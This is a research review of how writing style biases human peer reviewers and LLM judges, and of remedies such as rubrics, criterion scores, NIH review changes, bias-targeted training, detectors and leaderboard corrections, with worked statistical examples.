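Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested whether a common style would make model judges more accurate. They collected 224 high-school students' answers to mathematics exam questions and compared the models' scores with those of expert graders. Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least two points off for 28.7% of the students' answers, but for only 12.8% of answers that language models had written to the same questions. GPT-5.2's rates were 41.1% and 26.9%. Two human graders never differed by two points or more on a sample of 50 student answers.

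If the students' unfamiliar style had caused these errors, rewriting the answers in a standard style should have fixed many of them. Mao and colleagues tried this with 72 badly misgraded answers, and 64 (88.9%) were still badly misgraded. The rewriting may not explain all eight improvements, because when researchers select only a judge's worst errors, some will disappear by chance on a second grading.

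The students' reasoning seems to have been a bigger problem for the judge than their style. When Gemini 3 Pro was badly wrong, it had often credited steps that didn't deserve it or missed gaps in the logic. Mao and colleagues also found that the students' mistakes were more varied and less predictable than the models'. Rewriting the sentences doesn't make unusual reasoning easier to assess, and correcting the reasoning would change the substance of the work.

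Very short answers allow a more complete form of normalisation. *Fairness or Fluency?* had a model write a natural response to a question and then make two copies that differed only in the answer, so any difference in the judge's verdict has to come from the answer. But the procedure also removed anything in the response that supported one answer over the other. Scientific papers consist largely of such support, so the method can't be extended to them.

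The rewriting model also makes changes of its own, as GPT-4o did with typos. The judge might favour the new style, as the older models tested by Laurito and colleagues favoured GPT-4's abstracts. No text has an advantage if they all end up in the same model's prose, but this requires the model to rewrite them all equally thoroughly.

A rewriting model is unlikely to affect all papers equally when some authors have already used the same model to polish their work. It may leave their text almost unchanged while simplifying or reinterpreting someone else's. It could drop a necessary hedge from a careful paper or clarify an argument that the author had left vague. Ji and colleagues found that even simple paraphrases of short research ideas sometimes changed the substance, and a full paper has many more places for such errors.

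A judge could limit this damage by first checking the original text for errors, then comparing the normalised versions for originality or importance. The rewriter's changes would not affect the check for errors, although style still could. Researchers could use the flawed and styled versions that Ji and colleagues created to test whether the whole procedure reduces the effect of style without hiding real flaws.

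## Rubrics and separate scores for each criterion

Review designers who can't hide a text's style can still try to limit its effect on the scores. They fix the criteria in advance, ask for a separate score on each one, and combine the scores by a known rule.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, follows all of these steps. GPT-5.4-mini compares each answer with a reference solution and scores it on ten dimensions, such as whether the result is correct, whether the answer identifies the legal issues and how well it is organised. The scores add up to a total out of 100, which converts to the German 0–18 grade scale. As long as organisation and terminology don't influence the other eight scores, they can affect the grade only through their own points.

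### How a halo effect gets around the weights

Suppose a conference scores papers out of 10 on each of four criteria, and an author has a paper edited without changing the science. The table shows the scores if the reviewer rewards the better prose only under clarity, and if a halo effect also adds one point to every other score.

| Criterion | Weight | Original | Edited, no halo | Edited, with halo |
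|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 40% | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Significance | 30% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Originality | 20% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Clarity | 10% | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **5.3** | **5.6** | **6.5** |

A three-point gain in clarity adds only 0.3 points to the total without a halo, but 1.2 points with one. The extra 0.9 points come from criteria that have nothing to do with writing. With the halo, the edited paper would beat a competitor with a total of 6.0.

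Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If good prose adds h points to every criterion score s, and the weights w add up to 1, the total is

Σ wⱼ(sⱼ + h) = Σ wⱼsⱼ + h.

Changing the weights does not remove h. Even if the conference gave clarity no weight, the edited paper in the example would still gain a full point.

Averaging scores across more criteria reduces independent errors but not a halo effect. If a reviewer's errors on four equally weighted criteria are independent and typically about one point, the average score is typically off by about half a point. But a halo that adds one point to each score also adds one point to the average. A form with many criteria can therefore make a biased average look more reliable than it is.

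### Criterion scores and racial gaps at the NIH

The largest study of whether separate scores limit bias in human reviewers examined racial bias, not style bias. In 2009, the NIH began asking reviewers to score grant applications from 1 (best) to 9 separately on significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. The NIH mainly wanted to give applicants more information, but psychological research suggested that scoring fixed criteria might also reduce bias.

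*NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) examined applications from 2014 to 2016 for the R01, a major NIH research grant. The study matched 890 applications led by Black scientists with 1,676 led by White scientists of the same gender and career stage, in the same area of science and at institutions with similar NIH funding. The Black scientists' overall scores were 0.47 points worse on average, or 0.35 worse after further adjustments. Near the funding cutoff, a 0.3-point difference can move an application from the 15th percentile to the 20th, which can decide whether it is funded.

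Erosheva and colleagues found that Black scientists had worse average scores on all five criteria. Once the analysis included these scores, the gap in overall scores fell to about 0.01 points. The researchers had suspected that reviewers combined the criteria differently depending on the applicant's race, for example by treating the same weakness more severely in a Black scientist's application. They found a small difference of this kind for the approach criterion, but differences in how reviewers combined the scores rarely changed the overall score by as much as 0.1 points. They conclude that the criterion scores "absorb rather than mitigate" the disparity. A fixed formula for combining the scores would therefore have left most of the gap in place.

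The study can't show how much of the gap was bias, because the criterion scores could also reflect differences in research topics or in applicants' mentoring and professional networks. It also can't show whether some reviewers formed an overall opinion first and then chose criterion scores to match it.

After a panel discussion, the NIH asks reviewers who have changed their overall score to update their criterion scores too, but only 43% of these reviewers did.

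There is no clear sign that criterion scores narrowed the funding gap between Black and White scientists. The NIH funded 16.1% of Black scientists' R01 applications and 29.3% of White scientists' in 2000–2006, compared with 10.2% and 18.5% in 2014–2016. In both periods, the rate for Black scientists was about 55% of the rate for White scientists. Other parts of the review process also changed, as did the way researchers recorded race, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of criterion scores.

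### Removing the scores for investigators and institutions

The NIH's 2025 framework removes the numerical scores for investigators and their environment, the scores that most directly reflect reputation. The University of Kentucky's slides, *nih simplified review framework*, describe the problem as "giving big names a pass and unknowns extra scrutiny". Federal regulations require reviewers to evaluate both criteria, so reviewers still assess them without a score and consider them when choosing the overall score.

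Erosheva and colleagues estimated how much the overall score changed when one criterion score changed by a point and the others stayed the same. The old scores for investigators and environment had little direct connection with the overall score.

| Criterion | Change in overall score (points) |
|---|---|
| Approach | 0.60 |
| Significance | 0.26 |
| Innovation | 0.13 |
| Investigators | 0.06 |
| Environment | 0.02 |

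If a famous name improved only the investigator score by one point, this model would predict a 0.06-point improvement in the overall score. If it improved all five scores by one point, the model would predict an improvement of about 1.06 points. Removing the investigator and environment scores is therefore likely to matter only if it also makes reviewers less influenced by reputation when they score the research itself.

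There is little published evidence on whether this has happened. NIH began using the framework in summer 2025. Its *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (January 2026) offered video excerpts from interviews with review panel chairs. Chairs can say whether the new form is easier to use, but they can't easily tell whether a famous applicant would have scored lower if reviewers hadn't known the name.

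*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) simulates part of the new framework with scores from 2014 to 2016, because the researchers had no data from the framework itself. They studied which applications panels selected for discussion, a step that eliminates about half of them. Panels discussed 56.4% of White scientists' applications and 43.9% of Black scientists'. The researchers turned the old investigator and environment scores into pass-or-fail judgements, using different cutoffs, and estimated how the gap would change.

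Realistic cutoffs did not substantially change the result. Under the assumption that reviewers assess all the criteria together, the choice of cutoff made almost no difference. Under the assumption that they form an overall opinion before scoring the approach, the gap was largest when only investigator scores of 1 and 2 counted as a pass, and far more White than Black scientists had scores that good.

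The framework's most promising possible benefit is that scores for significance, innovation and approach might improve if reviewers think less about reputation. Prakash and colleagues couldn't detect this in their simulation because they kept the old scores for those criteria. Their result also concerns race, and the effect on unknown scientists in general could be different.

Other changes make it hard to compare outcomes before and after 2025. According to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, panels are discussing only 30–35% of applications, down from about 50%. This reduction runs through the October 2026 funding round and is due to a backlog from the 2025 lapse in federal funding. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) proposes placing applications in three broad categories of overall impact. In a better test,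 separate groups of reviewers would score the same applications using the old and new forms, much as Nakamura and colleagues did with redacted applications.

### Fixed questions at journals

Journals have tried a looser structure, in which reviewers answer a fixed list of questions. In August 2022, Elsevier introduced nine such questions at 220 journals, partly because reviewers of the same paper rarely comment on the same aspects. In *Structured peer review*, Malički and Mehmani (2024) examined a random tenth of these journals to see how reviewers answered the questions, how often two reviewers of the same paper agreed, and whether agreement had changed since the questions' introduction.

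More agreement between reviewers would make reviews easier for editors to use, but it wouldn't show that the reviews were less biased, because two reviewers who are both impressed by a paper's prose will agree. Detecting a style bias would require comparing reviews of edited and unedited versions of the same papers.

The microbiology journal *mSphere* began a six-month pilot of a similar form in November 2024, described in *Structured reviews pilot in mSphere* (Imperiale, 2024). Reviewers answer separate questions about the clarity of the writing, the use of controls and the citations, but they also write an ordinary review. The form can remind them to check the controls, but it doesn't limit how much the writing affects their recommendation.

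*The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* compared retractions under different kinds of review. Retractions were more common where reviewers received optional guiding questions than where they had to complete a form or checklist, or where they received no guidance at all. If structure itself prevented bad papers from being published, optional questions should have done better than no guidance, so other differences between journals may explain the pattern. Many of the extra retractions involved fake reviews or disputes over authorship and ethics, which are weak evidence of how reviewers respond to prose.

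### Rubrics for model judges

Soumik's 2025 experiments compared several remedies on the same five model judges. With the rubric, a judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 and then chose a winner. With step-by-step reasoning, it wrote an analysis before choosing. The combined prompt required both, and the judge used it with the answers in each order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie.

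The table shows how often each judge agreed with human preferences on 400 pairs from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench.

| Judge | No remedy | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
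| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |

The rubric alone made little difference. Agreement changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 4 or 5 points. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5% and changed the other judges' accuracy by no more than two points. If rubrics directed judges' attention to substance, they should have helped most on these pairs.

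Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown more than the other remedies did. Claude's bias score fell from 0.68 to 0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Claude's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 74% to 87%. But a score of 0.49 is still a strong preference, and step-by-step reasoning increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A judge that writes out its analysis may find more strengths in a longer answer, but Soumik did not test this explanation.

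A judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A drop in the share of ties Claude declared on MT-Bench, from 24% to 12%, may partly explain this. People had chosen a winner in about three-quarters of those pairs, so a judge that declares fewer ties has more chances to agree with them. In the Markdown test, however, a tie is always the right verdict. Fewer ties can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning alone cut Claude's ties to 4% and still reduced the bias.

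Soumik's experiment tests only part of the case for structure, because the judges chose the winner themselves and nobody added up the criterion scores. Judges vary widely in how closely their verdicts follow those scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure this with a regression that predicts the overall verdict from the criterion scores. R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain, ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

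The paper treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, but this part could also include random variation and legitimate concerns that the rubric doesn't cover. A high R² doesn't show that a judge is fair, because R² would also be 1 if good prose raised every criterion score and the judge averaged those scores. In the NIH data, the criterion scores explained almost all of the racial gap, but the gap was still there.

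Calculating the verdict from the criterion scores would stop a judge from ignoring them. Whether it would also reduce style bias depends on how style affects those scores.

### Which scores respond to style

Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected criterion scores in their 2026 test of confident and hedged papers. Each of the six model reviewers scored soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4, then gave an overall rating in the same reply. If separate scores limited the effect of wording, only the clarity scores should have changed.

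All six models gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence. Clarity scores rose significantly only in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the confident wording raised the scores for the science without detectably changing the clarity score.

A halo effect from clear prose probably doesn't explain the result in those three models, because they didn't rate the confident versions as clearer. They may have treated the many hedges as a sign of weak evidence, which would be partly justified where the hedges weakened the claims. Whatever the cause, giving clarity a low weight would not have limited the effect.

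The models handled differences between native-like and non-native-like English much better. Four of the six gave the native-like versions higher clarity scores, while the scores for soundness, significance and evidence barely changed.

However, the rubric may not be the reason for this. Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that left out both the written criteria and the separate scores. Claude's overall ratings still showed no preference for native-like English. Removing only the written criteria also barely changed its preference for confident papers over hedged ones, with a ratio of 8.8 compared with 9.0 under the full prompt.

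The written reviews also changed with the wording. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, labelled the positive and negative remarks in each review. Confidently worded papers received more favourable remarks about their methodology, theory and contribution, as well as their presentation. To someone who read only the review, the effect of the wording would therefore look like a judgement about the science. Asking a judge to justify each score may not reveal that wording influenced it.

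Superficial rewording can raise a model reviewer's scores for soundness and contribution even more than its score for presentation. Human reviewers can also fail to judge criteria separately. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, padding raised scores on all four criteria.

In the tests by Soumik and by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the model gave all its scores in one reply. Neither study tested whether scoring each criterion in a separate request would reduce the effect of wording.

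### Specific checks instead of broad scores

A broad criterion leaves the judge to decide what to look for. A score from 1 to 5 for accuracy, for example, could reflect the arithmetic, the sources or how authoritative the answer sounds. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends breaking broad criteria into testable properties. For a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents, "accurate" could mean that the documents support every claim, that dates and numbers match the source, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. A program can check some properties without a model judge, such as whether an answer contains a citation.

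The same approach could work for parts of a scientific paper. Instead of scoring the evidence from 1 to 5, a judge could check whether the paper states its sample size and whether the numbers in the abstract match those in the results. Confident wording shouldn't change the answer to either question.

These questions are useful because they are specific. A question with only two possible answers can still be vague. "Is the evidence convincing?", for example, is as vague with a yes-or-no answer as with a five-point scale. NIH reviewers choose between two options when they judge expertise and resources, but they still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

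A two-option scale can even make a small bias larger. Suppose confident wording raises a judge's rating of the evidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 5% of the range. If the judge must instead answer yes or no, and 20% of the papers are just below the cutoff, the same rise could change the answer for all of them. In the simulation by Prakash and colleagues, the position of the cutoff also affected the racial gap under one of the two models.

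*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some indirect support for specific criteria. It found that model judges came closest to human raters when the score description referred to something visible in the text. They did worse when the description depended on outside knowledge, such as what is typical of essays by people learning English. The judges also tended to err in the same direction, so adding more of them would not correct the error. Scores for originality may have the same problem, since originality depends on what others in the field have already done.

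The two examples of visible qualities in that comparison, how well an essay holds together and how wordy an answer is, are both mainly about style. A model's agreement with people on these qualities doesn't show that it can check substance equally well.

The wording of a criterion can also help predict the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicted model judges' verdicts on two benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, better than chance using only the rubric text, without the question or the answer. Certain phrases may make a judge more likely to say a criterion is met, but some criteria are also harder to satisfy than others, which would make even a fair judge's verdicts predictable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* doesn't claim that the rubric wording caused the verdicts.

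None of these studies directly tested whether specific checks reduce style bias. Such a test would have the same judge assess plain and restyled versions of the same papers, once with broad scores and once with specific checks, and would calculate the totals by formula. It should also include papers with serious errors that the checks don't cover. Otherwise, a list of trivial checks could appear to solve the problem because it covers neither the style nor most of the science.

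### Errors that rubrics introduce

A model's scores can depend on how the prompt presents the scale, even when the criteria and answers stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the descriptions of the five scores from worst to best, from best to worst or in random order. They also replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. They measured how closely each judge's scores followed scores from people or from GPT-4.1.

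For GPT-4o, these changes shifted the correlations by at most about 0.03. Smaller models were less stable. On one set of 320 answers, shuffling the descriptions lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation with GPT-4.1 from 0.66 to 0.51.

Some unusual layouts improved the results. Listing the best score first raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.57 to 0.59 on one benchmark and from 0.55 to 0.58 on another. These gains are small, and the same layout lowered GPT-4o's correlation with GPT-4.1 on two other sets of answers, so a layout that helps on one set may not help on another.

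Reference answers in the prompt can also distort the scores. When the reference answer had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to give other answers a similar score. A reference answer with full marks did not have this effect and produced the most accurate scores.

Models may also rely on what a number usually means instead of the definition in the rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on each scale but kept the descriptions, so that the description of the best answer had the lowest number. The researchers then converted the scores back and compared them with the judge's original scores. They also had each judge repeat the original task to allow for random variation. Reversing the numbers did not improve consistency in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in most it reduced consistency by more than the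 study's threshold of 0.02. This could matter if a funder used a model with the NIH's scale, on which 1 is the best score.

These errors can affect plain and polished texts alike, so they aren't style biases, but they mean that a style bias measured with one version of a rubric may differ with another. Li and colleagues suggest scoring each answer with several versions and combining the results, though they did not test this. Combining scores could reduce errors caused by the layout, but a preference for polished prose that appears with every version would remain in the combined score.

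## Training the judge and adjusting its scores

If a judge still favours polished text after organisers have hidden the names and fixed the criteria, training might teach it to ignore the polish. Organisers could instead correct its scores afterwards, or average them with other judges' scores.

### Training human reviewers

Training has done little to improve human reviewers. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review by Hesselberg and colleagues, covers ten randomised trials, eight with journal reviewers and two with grant reviewers. The training included workshops, mentoring, videos, checklists and written feedback. In the only trial that measured error detection, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Training had little or no effect on how editors and others rated the reviews. Most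 of the trials were small, and Cochrane has little confidence in most of the evidence.

Any gain from training may also fade. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *BMJ* in which reviewers who used a self-taught package found more errors and rejected more manuscripts, but the improvement did not appear to last.

None of the outcomes in the Cochrane review measures bias toward style or prestige. Ratings of review quality are also a doubtful measure of success, because raters in the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues gave padded reviews higher marks. Finding more errors could make reviewers rely less on polish as a sign of sound research, but the trained reviewers still missed almost two-thirds of the errors.

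In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) tried to teach only what each number on the NIH's 1-to-9 scale means. They randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch an 11-minute video or no video. The professors then scored four short descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness. Those who watched the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. They also agreed more with each other (0.89 compared with 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement).

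However, the descriptions in this experiment came word for word from the NIH's definitions, which the video had just explained, and nobody read a proposal. Such training could make harsh and lenient reviewers score more alike, but it gives them no practice at judging the science separately from the writing.

### Training a model on biased examples

Engineers can train a model judge on thousands of examples that target a particular bias. Zhou and colleagues did this for twelve biases, including preferences for long answers, attractive formatting and confident wording. For each stylistic bias, GPT-4o wrote answers that strongly displayed the favored style but contained subtle errors, and the judge was trained to prefer a better answer to the same question. GPT-4o then checked the examples, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% in which the answer with the favored style was not worse.

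The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples of each bias, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict. They also turned the same model into a reward model. The table compares training with and without the biased examples. "Verdicts lost" is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the researchers added a misleading cue.

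| Judge built on Qwen2.5-7B | Verdicts lost | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Reasoning judge, ordinary examples only | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning judge, biased examples added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model, ordinary examples only | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| Reward model, biased examples added | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

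Training on the biased examples roughly halved the reasoning judge's lost verdicts compared with ordinary training, and cut the reward model's by more than half. But both judges were then more accurate with the misleading cue than without it. A judge that ignored style should be about equally accurate in both cases.

The judges may have over-corrected. In the stylistic training examples, the cue always appeared in a wrong answer, and the test also put it in the worse answer. A judge could therefore do well by treating headings or confident wording as a sign of error. The share of lost verdicts would not reveal this, because it counts only mistakes caused by adding the cue to the worse answer. A fairer test would also add the cue to the better answer and check whether the judge then rejects that answer.

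Adding more biased examples did not help. With one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, the reasoning judge lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts. With equal numbers of each, it lost 11.9%. Its agreement with the correct preferences on RMB, a general test of judges, also fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

### Prompting the judge to reconsider

Companies that use a closed model as a judge usually can't retrain it this way, but they can add a second model that checks its verdicts. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained small models to detect four biases, including a preference for longer answers. The detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds a bias, the judge receives the analysis and chooses again. This repeats until the detector finds no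 bias or the judge reaches a limit on attempts.

The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter detector with eight judges from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points, but most of the gain came from the length test, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points. It rose by 9.9 points when the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer, and by 8.5 points when the wrong answers had a more cheerful tone.

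The length test was extreme. Correct answers to the mathematics problems contained only the final result and averaged two tokens, while wrong answers included the working and averaged 139. Deleting the working shortens an answer but also removes the evidence that the result is right.

Removing a length bias also can't account for all of the gain. With the detector's help, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 92% of these pairs. It was right on both this form and the original form, where the correct answer also included the working, for only 44% of pairs. Even if it was right on the original form of the 8% it got wrong here, its accuracy on the original pairs was at most 52%. Removing a length bias might restore a judge's original accuracy, but it shouldn't raise accuracy that far above it. The detector may have solved the problems itself, or its warnings may have pushed the judge toward the shorter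 answer.

Yang and colleagues checked for the second possibility with problems in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only to answer "biased" or "not biased" got all of these wrong, so it had apparently learned that choosing the longer answer was always a mistake. The detector trained to write an analysis stayed accurate.

The gains were much smaller on existing benchmarks. On LLMBar, the same 8-billion-parameter detector raised the judges' average accuracy in the length test from 68.1% to only 69.1%. A 14-billion-parameter detector raised it to 79.2%, so the detector's size may matter a great deal on unfamiliar material.

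Telling a judge to avoid bias achieved little. The instruction raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the researchers' own length test from 56.2% to 57.6%, while with the detector, accuracy was 94.0%. GPT-4o improved from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's yes-or-no finding of bias, and to 91.2% when it also received the analysis. Kahneman and colleagues doubted the value of making people aware of their biases. Their doubts seem to apply to general warnings to models too, but specific criticism of a verdict can be more effective.

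### Telling the judge what style it is reading

The SciStyleExtractor module tells the judge what style a research idea is written in and warns against rewarding it. Ji and colleagues tested it on four general-purpose judges. The table averages their results over three settings with different amounts of background literature. A lower style bias index and a higher substance recognition rate are better.

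| Judge | Style bias index, before → after | Substance recognition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.566 → 0.501** | **0.504 → 0.759** |

The module helped the judges recognise substance much more than it reduced their response to style. The average style bias index fell by only 11%, and it rose in the two larger judges. These judges may have used more of the scoring scale, which would raise both the style bias index and the recognition rate. Strong and weak ideas would tie less often, and each tie counts as a failure in the recognition rate. Scores for the same idea could also vary more between styles.

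The module would therefore be more useful for choosing among ideas of different quality than for giving two versions of one idea the same score. With it, judges scored a strong, plainly written idea above a weak, persuasively written one in 89.9% of cases, up from 55.4%.

A judge can also achieve a high success rate on that measure by over-correcting. In another experiment, an untrained language model wrote the notes on style for Qwen3.5-4B. The judge then preferred the strong, plain idea every time, but its recognition of substance fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its style bias index doubled to 1.28. A judge that marked down all persuasive writing could produce this pattern, and Ji and colleagues also conclude that the judge over-corrected. Pairs with a strong, persuasive idea and a weak, plain one would test for this directly.

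### Biases that were not in the training

A trained judge will encounter styles its training did not cover, especially if it provides the rewards for training another model. None of these three studies reports how a judge or module trained on some biases performs on others.

Zhou and colleagues provide indirect evidence suggesting that resistance to one set of misleading cues transfers poorly to another. They trained a reward model on OffsetBias, an earlier collection of attractive answers with serious errors that was not designed around the twelve biases in their test. This reduced the verdicts lost from 33.3% to 29.6%. Training with the same objective on examples designed for the twelve biases reduced them to 14.4%, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

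Resistance to a single bias may transfer better to new subjects. Yang and colleagues trained their length-bias detector only on mathematics problems, but it also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%. This result doesn't show whether resistance to one bias transfers to another. A direct test would train a judge on eleven of Zhou's twelve biases, measure the remaining one, and repeat this for each bias.

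### Subtracting the effect of length and formatting

Two chatbot leaderboards began adjusting their rankings for style in 2024. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Its length-controlled version estimates how often the chatbot would win if the two answers were equally long. Chatbot Arena's style control, described earlier, applies the same idea to human votes.

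The correction formula given earlier adds the effect of style, γ(s_A − s_B), to the difference in quality between two chatbots and converts the sum into the probability that A wins. Suppose the style measure s is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 for plain text. When both answers are plain, A wins 62% of the time, which corresponds to a sum of 0.5. When only A's answer is formatted, A wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a sum of 1.0. The regression therefore estimates a quality difference of 0.5 and a γ of 0.5. If half the comparisons are of each kind, A wins about 68% overall, but the corrected ranking is based on a 62% win rate.

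That correction is right if A wins more often because voters like formatting. But A might use headings and lists mainly for questions where it has a more thorough answer. Voters could then be indifferent to formatting and still choose A more often when it formats, because those answers are better. The votes would be the same in both cases, so the regression would make the same correction, and in the second case it would take away credit that A deserved.

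The same mistake can wrongly lower other chatbots' scores, because the leaderboard uses one γ for all of them. Suppose chatbot C always formats its answers and D never does, and C wins 62% of the time only because its answers are better. If γ is wrongly estimated at 0.5, the correction attributes C's whole advantage to formatting and ranks the two as equals. If better chatbots generally format more, the correction will penalise the best ones most.

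Researchers could avoid this by estimating γ from rewrites that change an answer's style but not its content. If a judge evaluates the same answer with and without formatting, the difference in its verdicts can't be due to thoroughness.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers

Conferences have long adjusted human scores for a different problem. Some reviewers are harsher than others, so a paper's average depends partly on who reads it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the correction they used as chairs of NeurIPS 2014. It divides each score into three parts:

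score = f + b + ε.

The first part, f, is what all reviewers of the paper share. The second, b, is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the third, ε, is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The model can estimate b because each reviewer scored about four papers, which other reviewers also scored. The correction then subtracts b from the reviewer's scores.

The estimate has to be cautious, because a reviewer with low scores may simply have disliked those four papers. The variance of b was 0.24 and that of ε was 1.27. Suppose a reviewer's four scores are on average one point below what the papers deserve. Even if the papers' true quality were known, the best estimate of the reviewer's harshness would be

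0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27/4) ≈ 0.43 points.

The correction would raise each of that reviewer's scores by 0.43 points, not a full point.

Differences in reviewers' harshness explained only about 9% of the variation in scores, while the opinion reviewers shared of each paper and their individual opinions each explained about 46%. If reviewers elsewhere are similar, training them to use the scale in the same way, as Sattler and colleagues tried to do, would remove only a small part of their disagreement.

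This correction doesn't remove a style bias. If every reviewer gives polished papers an extra half point, the half point becomes part of f, which Cortes and Lawrence call the paper's objective quality. If only some reviewers reward polish, most of the effect ends up in ε, because those reviewers raise their scores only for the polished papers.

Adding a style term to the formula would not solve the problem either. A chatbot writes many answers in different styles, so a leaderboard can compare its formatted answers with its plain ones. A submitted paper has only one style, and all its reviewers read the same text. The conference can tell from their scores that one reviewer responds to polish more than another does, but not how much of the shared score comes from polish. It would need a second version of the paper in a different style to find that out.

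*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related correction to model judges. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of ratings for the ten models. A small neural network then adjusted how much each verdict counted, based on how similar the two answers being compared were to the judge's own. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all ten judges.

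On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between the judges' ratings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method works well against self-preference because each judge favours a different model, so the preferences partly cancel in the average. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of themselves were between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges' ratings of them. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer wordy answers, those answers will also get higher average ratings, and their method may reinforce that preference.

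### Adding more judges

Averaging has the same limitation in any panel. Suppose each judge's score equals the paper's quality plus a shared bias B and an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n judges is

B² + σ²/n.

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. For example, suppose two papers are equally good, but every judge gives the polished one an extra 0.5 points. Each score also has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.

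| Judges | Random error in each paper's average | Shared bias | Chance that the polished paper wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 92% |

A larger panel makes the unfair result more likely because there is less random error to offset the bias. It would also make the verdict look more reliable, since another panel of 16 would probably choose the same paper.

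#### Human panels

Random error is large in conference review, so extra reviewers can help. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of the papers. The expected figure would have been 35.1% if both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate. One committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. In a smaller version of the experiment at the 2014 conference, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers.

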